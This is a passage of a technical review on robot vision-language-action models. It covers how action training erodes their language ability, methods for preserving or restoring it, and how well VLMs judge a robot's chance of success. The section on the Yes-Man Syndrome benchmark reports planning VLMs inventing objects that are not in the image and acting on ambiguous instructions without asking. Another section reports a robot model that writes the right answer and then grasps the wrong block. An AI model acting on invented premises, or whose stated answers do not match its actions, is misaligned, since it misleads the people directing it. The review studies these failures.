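Many VQAv2 questions have yes-or-no answers, and always replying "yes" would score about 26%. Both robot models scored far lower. As with SEED-Bench, this suggests that they often failed to produce an answer at all, so the scores are weak evidence of whether the models still recognised what was in the picture.

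The EQA rows measure the abilities closest to those a robot would need to judge its own chances of success. The original VLM, PaliGemma, was already weak there, answering only about one in five spatial questions correctly. A robot model that recovered all of its language ability would therefore still be a poor judge of whether the bottle is close enough to grasp.

The result for π0.5 is surprising because its developers trained it on text as well as actions, partly to preserve its language. Aissi and colleagues do not name the checkpoints they used or state whether π0.5 had further training on LIBERO. It probably had, because it succeeded in 88% to 96% of attempts, which would be unlikely for a general-purpose robot model in a simulator it had not been trained on. If so, the further training may have caused the low scores, which would then be weak evidence about π0.5 as its developers released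 it.

The PriorVLA experiments support this reading. Guo and colleagues asked π0.5 to name objects, read digits, count, describe a scene and predict the robot's next subtask. It answered all of these coherently before further training, but after they fine-tuned the full model on robot tasks, its answers were "non-semantic and unreadable". They showed only a handful of examples and did not run a benchmark.

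Anyone who wants a robot model to state its chance of success should therefore test the exact version that will control the robot. Most owners fine-tune a general model on their own tasks before using it, and a model that could answer questions when they downloaded it may lose that ability during fine-tuning.

### Is the knowledge erased or cut off?

A model that replies "Wood Wood Wood" may have lost the ability to recognize what is in the picture, or it may still recognize it but be unable to put it into words. A small amount of text training might be enough if only the wording is impaired, but a model that has lost the recognition itself has to learn it again.

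The garbled captions suggest that π0.5 kept some ability to name what is in a scene. Aissi and colleagues note that it often produced words that fitted the scene, such as "Kitchen pan" or "Robot", but could no longer form a sentence with them.

Häon and colleagues looked for surviving knowledge inside the network. Each layer of a language model contains a feedforward block, whose output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

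$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, w_i$$

The input $x$ determines the weights $f_i(x)$, while the vectors $w_i$, called value vectors, stay the same for every input. Each value vector has the same format as the network's final state, so the language head can convert it into a ranking of tokens. If the top tokens for a vector are all words for speed, the vector probably represents something like speed.

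One study examined ten randomly chosen value vectors from each layer of PaliGemma and of a π0 model built on it. A vector counted as interpretable if at least four of its top 30 tokens followed a common pattern. The share of interpretable vectors was about the same in both models. Action tokens had entered every layer of the π0 model and were most common in the last, but fewer than a quarter of the vectors had changed to serve action prediction.

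These meanings also affect what the robot does. In simulation, Häon and colleagues increased the weights of groups of vectors associated with "fast" or "slow" in OpenVLA. The arm moved about 28% farther on average with the "fast" groups than with the "slow" ones. OpenVLA had never received feedback on what its action tokens meant in words, so the link between the word and the movement must have formed as a by-product of imitation.

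This is good evidence that many individual concepts survive, but answering a question takes more than stored concepts. To use a vector that stands for "bottle", the network must activate it when shown a bottle, combine it with the rest of the question and carry the result to the output. The test covered only a small sample of stored vectors and none of these steps.

ChatVLA is a model trained for both conversation and robot control. According to Lian and colleagues' summary of the ChatVLA paper, robot training causes "spurious forgetting" by overwriting the alignment between images and text. It also causes interference, because control and understanding place competing demands on the same weights. On this view, a model can retain knowledge that it can no longer use in an answer.

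Researchers can also test what a robot model understands by watching what it does, which doesn't require the language head to produce words. In *From Intention to Execution*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed the instructions and objects in a set of simulated tasks and recorded whether the gripper came close to the correct object at any point, even if the grasp then failed. They tested two versions of π0, one that started from the released robot model and one that started from PaliGemma. Both were then trained on the robot dataset BridgeV2.

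| What changed | Reached the right object, from released π0 | Reached the right object, from PaliGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.0% | 100% |
| Less familiar verbs | 88.9% | 99.3% |
| Object described by its appearance | 95.5% | 99.0% |
| Negation added ("not the …") | 71.9% | 79.9% |
| Irrelevant objects added | 82.9% | 84.7% |
| Common sense needed | 89.5% | 93.7% |
| Common sense needed and confusing objects added | 38.9% | 55.0% |

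The two models handled most rewordings well. When the instruction said "a purple object" instead of "an eggplant", for example, they usually still reached for the eggplant. They must have kept some ability to interpret language, even if they could no longer express that understanding in words.

But the original scenes contained only the object to pick up and the place to put it, so a model could often reach for the right thing without understanding the instruction. The last row is a harder test. For example, a robot told to pick up a box of orange juice with an orange beside it has to use the words to choose between them. The version built from the released π0 reached the right object only 38.9% of the time. Adding only extra objects or only the need for common sense had lowered its success rate far less.

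That version also did worse on unfamiliar verbs than the one that started from PaliGemma, despite having had much more robot training. This fits the conclusion of Fang and colleagues that action training can erode a VLM's reasoning, but it doesn't prove it. The extra training also involved different robots and tasks, and this version completed fewer of the original tasks too.

The evidence suggests that action training leaves many of a model's simple concepts intact but breaks its ability to put them into words and weakens its ability to combine them. The last effect matters most for estimating success, because the model has to combine information about the object, its position, the instruction and the robot's own habits.

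A cleaner test would freeze the robot model's backbone, train only a new language head on ordinary questions, and do the same with the original VLM for comparison. If the two answered equally well, that would show the robot model's backbone had kept the knowledge through its training on actions. Aissi and colleagues recovered much of the lost language ability by merging the robot model's weights with PaliGemma's, but merging puts some of the original weights back, so it can't show how much the robot model had kept.

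### Remembering earlier robot tasks is a different matter

Work from 2026 on continual learning, in which a robot model learns one set of tasks after another, found that pretrained VLAs resist forgetting surprisingly well. Forgetting here usually means a drop in success on earlier robot tasks, so this finding doesn't contradict the loss of language. For example, if a model opens a drawer in 90% of attempts, and in 88% after learning to stack bowls, its forgetting is two percentage points.

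Every task in such a test requires movement, and the model is trained on movements throughout. Learning to stack bowls even gives it more practice at reaching and grasping, which also help with the drawer task, but it gets no practice at answering questions. A model that lost all its language before the first task could therefore still get a perfect score for not forgetting. The π0.5 model that Aissi and colleagues tested succeeded in up to 96% of its LIBERO attempts but answered only 8.2% of ordinary picture questions correctly.

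## Methods that keep or restore language in a robot model

Developers can preserve a robot model's language ability by keeping text in the training data, protecting the VLM's weights from the action loss, or writing the movements as text. They can also restore the ability after action training.

### Training on text and actions together

Co-training mixes robot demonstrations and text tasks in the same run, as RT-2 already did. The most detailed test of the idea comes from Lin and colleagues, whose robot model lost all its language when they trained it on demonstrations alone. They trained 89 policies on different mixtures, drawing on about 4,000 hours of robot and human manipulation and 50 million image-and-text samples. The loss for each example is

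$$\mathcal{L} = M_{\text{FM}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{FM}} + w\,M_{\text{CE}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{FM}}$ is the flow-matching loss on the movement, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the next-token loss on text, and $w$ sets the weight of the text. The masks $M$ switch the two terms on and off. A picture with a question uses only the text term, and a demonstration without any text uses only the movement term. Words count towards the loss again, so training corrects the language head when its word scores drift.

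The question-answering data came from two robotics collections with about 28 million question-answer pairs in total. The pairs cover where objects are, how they relate to each other, and which point in an image a phrase refers to. Lin and colleagues also tried written descriptions of robot movements, descriptions of people's hand movements in videos, demonstrations from other robots, and action tokens.

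The study also varied whether the extra data went into the same training phase as the target robot's demonstrations, an earlier phase only, or both. Question answering helped most when used in both phases. Descriptions of the robot's own movements helped only in the earlier phase, perhaps because they add little once the model is learning those movements directly.

When the training data included question answering, the VLM inside the robot model scored higher than the original PaliGemma 2 on most language and vision benchmarks. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of co-training, because the original had not been trained to follow instructions. But a model trained on all the useful kinds of data matched or came close to the instruction-trained version of PaliGemma 2.

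None of the other kinds of data improved the benchmark scores when used alone, although several consisted of text. Training a model to describe movements evidently doesn't teach it to answer questions about photographs, and training it on photographs may do just as little to help it answer questions about the robot's chance of success.

The model trained on all the useful data also succeeded more often at simulated tasks that were not in its training. Its success rate was 72.6%, a reported improvement of 36.4% over training on the target robot's data alone. On familiar tasks, co-training made no significant difference. Co-training requires extra data, and Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Actions as Language* that finding the right ratio of web data to robot data takes many training runs and real-world tests.

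Lin and colleagues also had some models write a description of the coming movement before making it, and fed that description to the action network. These models did no better than models that had only trained on such descriptions, and some did worse. The tasks were simple and had clear goals, so writing a description first may help more on harder tasks or ones with less clear goals. Still, the result shows that a robot model can benefit from training on text without generating any when it acts.

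### Protecting the backbone

Freezing the VLM leaves its language unchanged, but the robot performs much worse. Guo and colleagues found that success fell by almost half, and Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, report 0% performance with a frozen backbone. They argue that VLMs have not trained on robot data, so their internal states lack information needed for precise movement.

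Knowledge insulation lets the backbone learn about actions without receiving the action expert's gradients. A program compresses each demonstrated chunk of movement into a short string of action tokens, which the backbone learns to predict along with ordinary text. Meanwhile, the action expert learns the continuous version of the same movement by flow matching.

The expert reads the backbone's internal states through attention, in which each token compares its query $Q$ with other tokens' keys $K$ and takes a weighted mix of their values $V$. With $b$ for the backbone and $a$ for the action expert, and leaving out the attention mask, the expert's attention output is

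$$E_a = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(Q_a\,[\,\mathrm{sg}(K_b),\;K_a\,]^{\top}\right)\begin{bmatrix}\mathrm{sg}(V_b)\\ V_a\end{bmatrix}$$

The stop-gradient operator, sg, passes its input forward unchanged but treats it as a constant when gradients are calculated. The expert can therefore use everything the backbone computes, but its errors change only its own weights, so its random starting weights can no longer disrupt what the VLM learned from the web. A mask also prevents the two versions of the movement from attending to each other. The action tokens are used only in training, and the expert, which is faster, controls the robot.

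In one test, π0 was told to put a spoon in a bin and picked up a piece of trash instead. The insulated model completed the task. It also learned faster, since π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps to clear a table about as well. Predicting both versions of the movement adds about 20% to the computation needed for training, but the faster learning more than makes up for this. On LIBERO, the insulated model succeeded in 98.0% of attempts on the Spatial suite but only 85.8% on the ten long tasks, where the OpenVLA variant with continuous actions reached 94.5%.

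Driess and colleagues mostly measured whether the robot went for the object named in the command. Success on this test is weak evidence that a model can answer in words. π0-FAST followed commands well in their tests, but Aissi and colleagues found that it could answer only about one in ten ordinary questions about pictures.

Insulation also depends on action tokens, which brought no significant benefit in experiments by Lin and colleagues. One type worsened performance on unseen tasks. Both results can hold because the backbone in Lin and colleagues' models was already learning about movement from the action network's gradients. Insulation blocks those gradients, so the tokens are the backbone's only training signal about movement.

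A middle way is to limit how the weights can change. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 16, $A$ and $B$ together have only about 131,000, and training can change the matrix in at most 16 independent directions, though the change in each can be large.

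LoRA alone may not preserve a model's language ability. In *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment*, Dalal, Patel and colleagues (2026) used it to fine-tune a half-billion-parameter backbone on demonstrations. Within 10,000 steps, the model lost 94% of its accuracy on GQA, a test with questions about objects in photographs.

They therefore added a penalty for drifting away from the original VLM. A frozen copy processes the same images and instructions as the model in training, and the penalty is the average squared difference between their internal states:

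$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = \frac{1}{UNd}\sum_{u=1}^{U}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert h_{u,i}-\tilde{h}_{u,i}\rVert^2$$

Here $U$ is the number of layers, $N$ the number of image and text tokens, and $d$ the length of each internal state. For token $i$ at layer $u$, $h_{u,i}$ is the internal state of the model in training and $\tilde{h}_{u,i}$ is that of the frozen copy. A second loss trains the model to name the main direction of its next movement, such as "left" or "up". With both losses, the model kept about 65% of the original GQA accuracy, and each training step took 28% longer.

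### Writing movements as sentences

Robot commands look nothing like the text a VLM has learned from. Writing them as ordinary language narrows that gap. Suppose a gripper moves 4.8 centimetres forward, 2.1 to the right and 6.2 up during one chunk of actions. Zha, Hancock and colleagues, in *LAP*, convert such movements into sentences automatically. Their program adds up the small displacements in the chunk, which gives (+4.8, −2.1, +6.2) on axes that point forward, left and up. It then rounds the numbers and fills in a template with a verb, a direction, a distance and a unit:

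*move forward 5 cm, move right 2 cm, move up 6 cm*

Rotations work the same way, with phrases such as "rotate clockwise 35 degrees". No one has to annotate anything. The sentence records only the overall change in position, so the exact path and timing are lost.

VLM2VLA, the method of Hancock and colleagues, produces text at three levels before the robot moves. The model first names a subtask $l_i$, then writes a rough motion plan $m_i$ such as "move down and slightly forward", and finally writes out the commands $\bar{a}_i$ as numbers in plain text:

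$$p(\bar{a}_i, m_i, l_i \mid \bar{o}_i, L) = p(l_i \mid \bar{o}_i, L)\;p(m_i \mid l_i, \bar{o}_i)\;p(\bar{a}_i \mid m_i, l_i, \bar{o}_i)$$

where $\bar{o}_i$ is the camera image and $L$ the instruction. They used Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, to relabel an existing robot dataset in this format, then fine-tuned the 12-billion-parameter VLM Gemma 3 with LoRA. They also trained a version that used rarely used tokens for the digits in the commands, with everything else unchanged.

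The table gives scores on four of the twelve benchmarks. MMMU has college-level questions with images, TextVQA requires reading text in photographs, DocVQA requires reading text in documents, and RealWorldQA has questions about everyday scenes.

| Model | MMMU | TextVQA | DocVQA | RealWorldQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, the original VLM | 46.0 | 68.9 | 80.6 | 50.6 |
| VLM2VLA | 42.7 | 64.9 | 78.4 | 43.3 |
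| VLM2VLA with action tokens | 45.9 | 64.2 | 74.6 | 44.5 |
| MolmoAct, co-trained | 28.4 | 57.5 | 58.7 | 8.6 |
| π0.5, co-trained | 24.0 | 10.0 | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| OpenVLA | 26.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

VLM2VLA and the version with action tokens both kept most of their language ability, so the format of the commands can't be the main reason. Hancock and colleagues attribute the result to LoRA, but Dalal and colleagues' model lost its language ability despite LoRA, so something else probably contributed. Both versions of VLM2VLA had to write subtasks and motion plans in English throughout training, which kept training their language heads. They were also about 24 times larger than Dalal and colleagues' backbone.

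The wording did affect what the robot could do. When told to pick up the item above a picture of Ash Ketchum, a Pokémon character, VLM2VLA succeeded in 60% of attempts and the version with action tokens in 30%. The action-token version had kept its general knowledge but used it less when moving.

The low scores of π0.5 make it less clear whether co-training preserves language. Aissi and colleagues' poor results might have come from further training on LIBERO, but Hancock and colleagues got equally poor results from a π0.5 they describe as a released open-source model. Guo and colleagues, however, got coherent answers from π0.5 before fine-tuning it, in a handful of examples. Different checkpoints or prompts might explain the conflict.

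VLM2VLA is slow, taking a median of 6.1 seconds to write out the plan and commands for one cycle. The robot could move its gripper in any direction but not rotate it. After each cycle, another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, decided whether the subtask was complete or needed another try. VLM2VLA therefore did not judge its own progress, even though it kept most of its language. Hancock and colleagues leave training it to do so for future work.

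LAP avoids the delay by using its sentences only in training. The backbone learns to predict them, an action expert learns the continuous movements, and a stop-gradient separates the two, as in knowledge insulation. After training, the expert controls the robot at 25 commands a second. On three robots that were not in its training data, the model averaged over 50% success, about twice the rate of the best alternative.

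In their main experiments, Zha and colleagues measured robot success and errors in predicted movements, which give little evidence about general question answering. There is some reason to doubt that the model keeps this ability, because its backbone is trained mostly on one kind of sentence, and Lian and colleagues' model answered questions with robot commands after similarly narrow training.

### Repairing a trained model by merging

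All of these methods require control over the training. Aissi and colleagues instead start with a finished robot model and the VLM it came from. For each layer $l$, they subtract the VLM's weights from the robot model's to get a task vector, which contains everything that action training changed:

$$\Delta^{(l)} = \theta^{(l)}_{\text{VLA}} - \theta^{(l)}_{\text{VLM}}$$

Adding half of this difference to the VLM gives a model halfway between the two. With π0-FAST, the halfway model answered 21.7% of the VQAv2 picture questions correctly and failed every LIBERO task. The changes that damage language are in the same matrices as those that control the arm, so scaling all the changes by the same amount can't separate them.

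Singular value decomposition splits each difference into simpler pieces:

$$\Delta^{(l)} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}$$

Each piece responds to one pattern in the layer's input, $v_k$, and adds one pattern to its output, $u_k$. The singular value $\sigma_k$ is the strength of the piece. Aissi and colleagues give every piece its own coefficient $\alpha_k$ between 0 and 1:

$$\theta^{(l)}_{\text{merged}} = \theta^{(l)}_{\text{VLM}} + \sum_k \alpha_k\,\sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}$$

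For example, if the change to a layer has two pieces with strengths 3 and 1, coefficients of 0.2 and 1 reduce the first to 0.6 and leave the second at 1. The merged layer keeps a fifth of the larger piece and all of the smaller one.

A short training run finds the coefficients while all the original weights stay frozen. It uses images from LIBERO demonstrations, captions that PaliGemma wrote for them, and the actions that the robot model itself would take. The loss has four terms:

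$$\mathcal{L}(\alpha) = \lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \lambda_2 D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\alpha\,\|\,\pi_{\text{VLM}}) + \lambda_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{act}} + \lambda_4 D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\alpha\,\|\,\pi_{\text{VLA}})$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{act}}$ measure errors in the captions and actions. The two $D_{\text{KL}}$ terms penalise the merged model $\pi_\alpha$ when its outputs differ from those of the VLM or the robot model. Without the action term, the merged π0.5 wrote its best captions but never completed a task. Its caption score fell from 29.5 to 7.9 when the VLM $D_{\text{KL}}$ term was removed.

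The method has about 380,000 coefficients to learn, compared with about three billion weights in the backbone. The table's LIBERO column gives success on the Spatial, Goal and Object suites.

| Merged model | Captions (ROUGE-L) | VQAv2 | EQA, spatial questions | LIBERO success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, one coefficient per piece | 29.5 | 48.7% | 17.3% | 89%, 88%, 93% |
| π0.5, one coefficient per layer | 28.1 | 38.2% | 14.0% | 6%, 3%, 4% |
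| π0-FAST, one coefficient per piece | 18.6 | 28.9% | 14.1% | 61%, 73%, 80% |

Merging closed almost nine tenths of the gap in VQAv2 accuracy between π0.5 and PaliGemma, and π0.5's success rates changed by no more than three percentage points. Merging worked less well for π0-FAST. Its success rate fell by about nine percentage points on each suite, and its VQAv2 score is barely above the 26% that a model could get by always answering "yes". Aissi and colleagues suspect that π0-FAST's words and actions are harder to separate because both pass through the language head.

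Another experiment kept only the strongest pieces of each difference and set the rest to the VLM's weights. Captions were already good with 16 pieces per layer, but the robot needed at least 1,024 to succeed in more than 90% of attempts. The good captions are not very surprising, since a model with so few pieces is still close to the VLM. The robot's results are more informative, because they show that the ability to act is spread over many small changes.

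Merging requires the original VLM and works only if the robot model still has the same architecture. Aissi and colleagues tested it in simulation and fitted the coefficients on images from the same benchmark as the robot tests. It is unknown whether the restored language ability would still work on a physical robot.

### When text training makes the robot worse

Some evidence contradicts the benefits that Lin and colleagues found. Dalal and colleagues compared several training methods, including plain imitation (training on demonstrations alone). They tested these methods on LIBERO-PRO and on LIBERO-Plus, which varies conditions such as lighting, camera position and image noise.

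| Method | LIBERO-PRO, average success | LIBERO-Plus, average success |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen backbone | 43.1% | 59.9% |
| Co-training with knowledge insulation | 48.5% | 72.4% |
| Plain imitation | 61.0% | 85.1% |
| LAP | 66.9% | 81.8% |
| Anchoring and direction words | 71.9% | 90.3% |

Co-training with insulation did worse than plain imitation on both averages. The biggest drop on LIBERO-PRO came with reworded instructions, where text training might be expected to help most. The co-trained model succeeded 53.6% of the time there, compared with 91.1% for plain imitation. When objects swapped places, the co-trained model never succeeded, and plain imitation succeeded only 2.3% of the time. The co-trained model did slightly better than plain imitation with unfamiliar objects and changed lighting.

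These numbers come from Dalal and colleagues' own version of knowledge insulation, on a backbone with half a billion parameters. They used about 25,000 general picture questions and trained directly on a narrow set of tasks. Lin and colleagues used a backbone about six times larger and millions of questions chosen for robotics. Dalal and colleagues suggest that general web questions compete with the details of a specific task. That could explain the different results, but nobody has varied the model size, the amount of text and its relevance separately.

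Even if a model keeps its knowledge, the arm may not use it. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboSemanticBench*, give a robot a multiple-choice question and a set of blocks that stand for the possible answers. The robot has to pick up the right block. The questions cover arithmetic, school mathematics and general knowledge, with four or ten options. To separate knowing the answer from being able to grasp, they calculate

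$$\text{nSG} = \frac{\text{TSR}/\text{GSR} - 1/N}{1 - 1/N}$$

where TSR is the share of attempts in which the robot takes the correct block, GSR the share in which it grasps any block, and $N$ the number of options. A score of 0 means that the robot chooses no better than chance, and 1 means that every block it grasps is the right one. On arithmetic with four options, π0.5 grasped a block in 98.0% of attempts and the correct one in 32.8%, for a score of 0.11. It had the best average of the nine models tested, and most of the others averaged near zero or below.

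Yu and colleagues then added visual question answering to the training of one model, QwenGR00T. Its average success rate fell from 10.7% to 8.2%, and it did worse on all six sets of questions. The comparison measures which block the robot picks up, so it doesn't show whether the co-trained model could still answer the questions in words.

Another version had to write out its reasoning and its answer before moving. Average success rose to 16.0%, still below the 17.5% that a robot would get by always grasping a block at random. Yu and colleagues found that in about 90% of the arithmetic attempts where this version grasped a block but failed the task, it had written the correct answer and then picked up the wrong block. Someone who read only the text would have expected those attempts to succeed.

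### What the language tests leave out

The studies of these methods test language mainly through captioning and general questions about pictures. None of their main experiments involves asking a robot model how likely it is to succeed. The EQA questions come somewhat closer because they are about the state and position of objects in a robot setting, but they do not cover the robot's own performance.

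Two of the training tasks concern the robot itself. Zha and colleagues trained a model to describe how the robot had moved between two images, which improved success on two robots. Dalal and colleagues trained their model to name the direction of its next movement. They note that without such training, a model might name one direction while the arm moves in another. They also found that agreement between the named direction and the movement was positively correlated with task success. Disagreement might therefore be a useful warning sign, but someone outside the model has to check for it, and the model gives no estimate of its chance of success.

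A model that can answer questions again still needs information about how often it succeeds. The text used in these methods comes from web questions, captions and descriptions of movements, and it contains no information about how often this policy fails. Records of the policy's successes and failures could provide that information, but using them would require a different kind of training.

After merging restores their language, π0.5 succeeds in about 90% of its LIBERO attempts and π0-FAST in about 71%, so good estimates from the two models should differ by about 19 percentage points on average. But both models learned to write text from the captions of PaliGemma, which cannot control a robot, and the merging procedure does not reward them for giving different estimates.

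## What a vision-language model without action training can say about a robot's chances

A robot model's owner could ask a different model about the robot's chances instead of repairing the robot model's language ability. A VLM without action training can take the same camera image and answer in fluent sentences. It could be the model the robot model was built from, or a larger one such as GPT-6 Astra. But VLMs tend to be overconfident even about their own answers, and here the VLM would be estimating the chances of a robot it has no information about.

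### The VLM has never seen this robot act

Before the arm moves, the VLM has only the scene and the instruction to go on. It can see that the bottle stands near the edge of the table, but not that this policy often knocks bottles over. The best it can do is average over the policies that might be driving the arm:

$$P(Y=1 \mid o_1, \ell) = \sum_{\pi} P(\pi)\, P(Y=1 \mid o_1, \ell, \pi)$$

where $P(\pi)$ is how likely the VLM considers each policy. On the ten tasks where OpenVLA succeeded in 53% of attempts and UniVLA in 93%, a VLM that considered the two equally likely would estimate 73% on average, which is 20 points off for both.

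Rescaling could correct this error, but the VLM would still have to rank the attempts correctly by their chance of success. It may do so if the same scenes are hard for every policy. For example, any gripper will probably have more trouble with a wet glass than with a wooden block.

Success rates on LIBERO-PRO show how far different policies have trouble with the same tasks. In *MotorMind*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) compared robot models fine-tuned on LIBERO with their own system, which has no action-trained part. The MotorMind system uses an ordinary VLM, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, to look at the images and write short commands such as "move forward 12 mm", which a conventional controller carries out.

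| What changed | π0.5, fine-tuned | OpenVLA variant with continuous actions, fine-tuned | MotorMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.3% | 98.3% | 66.7% |
| Wording of the instruction | 98.3% | 96.7% | 58.3% |
| Objects | 95.0% | 86.7% | 46.7% |
| Positions of objects | 36.7% | 11.7% | 51.7% |
| Goal of the task | 23.3% | 10.0% | 58.3% |

Rearranging the objects or changing the goal drastically lowers the success rates of the two fine-tuned models but affects MotorMind much less. A rearranged table doesn't look harder than the original, so a VLM has no obvious reason to lower its estimate. Keeping the same estimate would be roughly right for MotorMind but far too high for π0.5. The two fine-tuned models share a pattern, so a VLM might predict a good deal if it were told how a policy had been trained and on which scenes.

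Another way to inform the VLM is to show it the robot's past attempts. *Learning Affordances at Inference-Time for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes a system in which a VLM splits a task into steps and a VLA carries them out. The prompt describes the kinds of commands the VLA is used to, but not when each command is feasible. The VLM has to infer that from earlier attempts, and it uses what it learns in later plans.

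Li and colleagues tested a similar system, Harness VLA, whose planner gives instructions to a frozen copy of the fine-tuned π0.5. It completed 31.7% of the unchanged LIBERO-PRO tasks without notes from earlier attempts, and 80.0% with notes from ten exploratory attempts per task. Since π0.5 was frozen, the planner must have been using it better. However, π0.5 reached 98.3% without any planner, so the planner may mainly have learned from the notes to avoid instructions that π0.5 handled badly. The test measured success rates, so it doesn't show whether the planner could have predicted them.

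No published study seems to have tested a VLM's stated probability of success, given before an attempt, against the results of a particular robot policy. Huang and colleagues do estimate success from the first observation alone, but they use a small trained network that reads the policy's internal activations. In MotorMind, a VLM fills in a "confidence" field each time it proposes a movement, but the main results don't compare those values with what happened next. The nearest evidence comes from software agents, whose estimates before starting a programming task ranked successes above failures only slightly better than chance.

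### Impossible and unclear instructions

Some instructions are impossible for any policy to carry out, such as picking up a bottle that isn't there. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether VLMs that plan for robots abstain in such cases.

They took 250 images from each of five robotics datasets and turned them into instructions in three steps. First, Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed the visible objects with their attributes, states and positions, and named some objects that were absent. Fixed rules then searched the lists for problems, such as an object too large for a container. Finally, templates turned each problem into an instruction. This produced 6,069 instructions in eight categories:

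| Category | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Missing object | "Give me the rubber duck", with no duck in view | 1,250 |
| Too little information | "Move that over there", with no one pointing | 1,246 |
| Missing ability | "Does the orange smell bad?" | 1,067 |
| False premise | "Turn off the monitor", when it is already off | 957 |
| Contradiction | "Give me the red wooden block without touching it" | 837 |
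| Several matching objects | "Move the wooden block", with several in view | 420 |
| Personal taste | "Hand me my favorite drink" | 242 |
| Physically impossible | "Put the keyboard inside the cup" | 50 |

A model passed if it expressed uncertainty, asked for clarification or declined to act. GPT-5.4 Mini graded the responses, after agreeing with human labels on 97.5% of a sample of 200.

Of the six main models, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, holding back on 39.0% of the instructions, and Qwen 3.5 27B did worst, at 9.2%. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google built for planning robot tasks, held back on 16.5%. The other three were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. On average, the six models held back in 41.3% of cases with a missing object but only 2.6% of cases with several matching objects.

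A larger model didn't help, as GPT-5.4 and its two smaller versions held back about equally often. More reasoning made things worse, and Yeke and colleagues suggest that it gives a model more chance to think of a workaround. They also sorted GPT-5.4's mistakes. In the largest group, with 964 cases, the model picked one of several possible targets without asking. In another 430, it invented a target that wasn't in the picture.

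Much of this behaviour depends on the prompt. On a subset of 1,000 instructions, Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 held back 18.2% of the time with the default prompt and 90.8% when the prompt explicitly allowed it to. Adding an example from each category raised the rate to 93.6%. But every instruction in the benchmark calls for holding back, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. We therefore can't tell whether the new prompts made the models better at recognizing when to hold back or just more likely to do so on any instruction.

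The benchmark also provides little evidence about the chance that a sensible instruction will succeed. Only 50 of the 6,069 instructions are physically impossible, and no robot tried to carry out any of the instructions.

### Judging a finished attempt

Judging whether a finished attempt succeeded should be the easiest task for a VLM, because the result is on camera. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) contains 1,176 failures and 1,021 successes, recorded in 14 public sources, 12 with real robots and two simulated. The labels come from the people or simulators that produced the recordings. About three quarters of the failures happened naturally, and the rest were staged or constructed.

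They gave 13 models the instruction and the recording and asked whether the task had succeeded. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that the model labels correctly:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{successes labelled correctly}}{N_+} + \frac{\text{failures labelled correctly}}{N_-}\right)$$

Guessing scores 0.5, as does always giving the same answer. The table shows the six general-purpose models, the best model trained to detect robot failures, and PaliGemma 2, which Navasardyan and colleagues ran in a separate comparison.

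| Model | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 0.65 |
| Guardian, a failure detector | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 0.53 |
| PaliGemma 2 3B | 0.51 |

The lower rows matter most to anyone who wants to ask the VLM that a robot model was built from about the robot's chances. PaliGemma 2, the successor to π0's backbone, did no better than guessing. Qwen3-VL 4B, the size of backbone that Lian and colleagues used, did better but was still wrong about a third of the time. If these models can't reliably tell whether an attempt has succeeded, they are unlikely to be good at predicting whether one will.

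Training a VLM to detect robot failures didn't help on these recordings. All five such models scored below the general-purpose VLMs they were made from, though for two of them the difference was tiny. One of them, RoboFAC, had a published accuracy of 80.6%, but 79.7% of the attempts in that test set were failures. On a FailBench subset with 30 failures and 30 successes, it labelled every failure correctly but also labelled 28 of the successes as failures.

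Accuracy depended heavily on which visual details distinguished success from failure. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.90 on one set of staged failures but only 0.60 on an assembly task board, where success may depend on whether a part is fully seated. No other model scored above 0.60 on the assembly tasks, and the average across all 13 models was 0.52. A wine bottle only half supported by its rack is likely to be much harder to recognise as a failure than one lying on the floor.

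### Judging an attempt while it is running

A judge assessing an attempt halfway through has to work out the purpose of the arm's movements. If the gripper descends beside the bottle and stops, this could be a missed grasp, a movement that ended too early or a deliberate pause before the next step.

Du, Kuang and colleagues (*AgentRoboCritic*, 2026) studied robots controlled directly by GPT-6 Astra, which writes numerical commands without any action training. They required it to state the intended result of every command, such as closing the gripper around the bottle. A second model, the critic, then received the task, the intended result and the images, and judged whether the command had worked. People labelled 400 commands in the same way, 34% as successful and 66% as failed.

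| Critic | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 79.25% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 78.25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 54.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra without the stated intention | 25.25% |

Always answering "failed" would match the labels 66% of the time, so even the best critics are only moderately better than a constant answer. When people rechecked the cases where they had disagreed with GPT-6 Astra, they decided the model was right in most of them, which would put agreement above 90%. But they rechecked only the disagreements, so they would have missed any cases where both they and the model were wrong.

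In the last row, GPT-6 Astra did not have the stated intention and labelled most commands "unverifiable" rather than predicting the wrong outcome. That is a sensible response to missing information. A robot model that outputs only movements doesn't state an intention for a judge to use. π0.5 names its current subtask, which might work as a stated intention if later training has not destroyed its ability to produce language.

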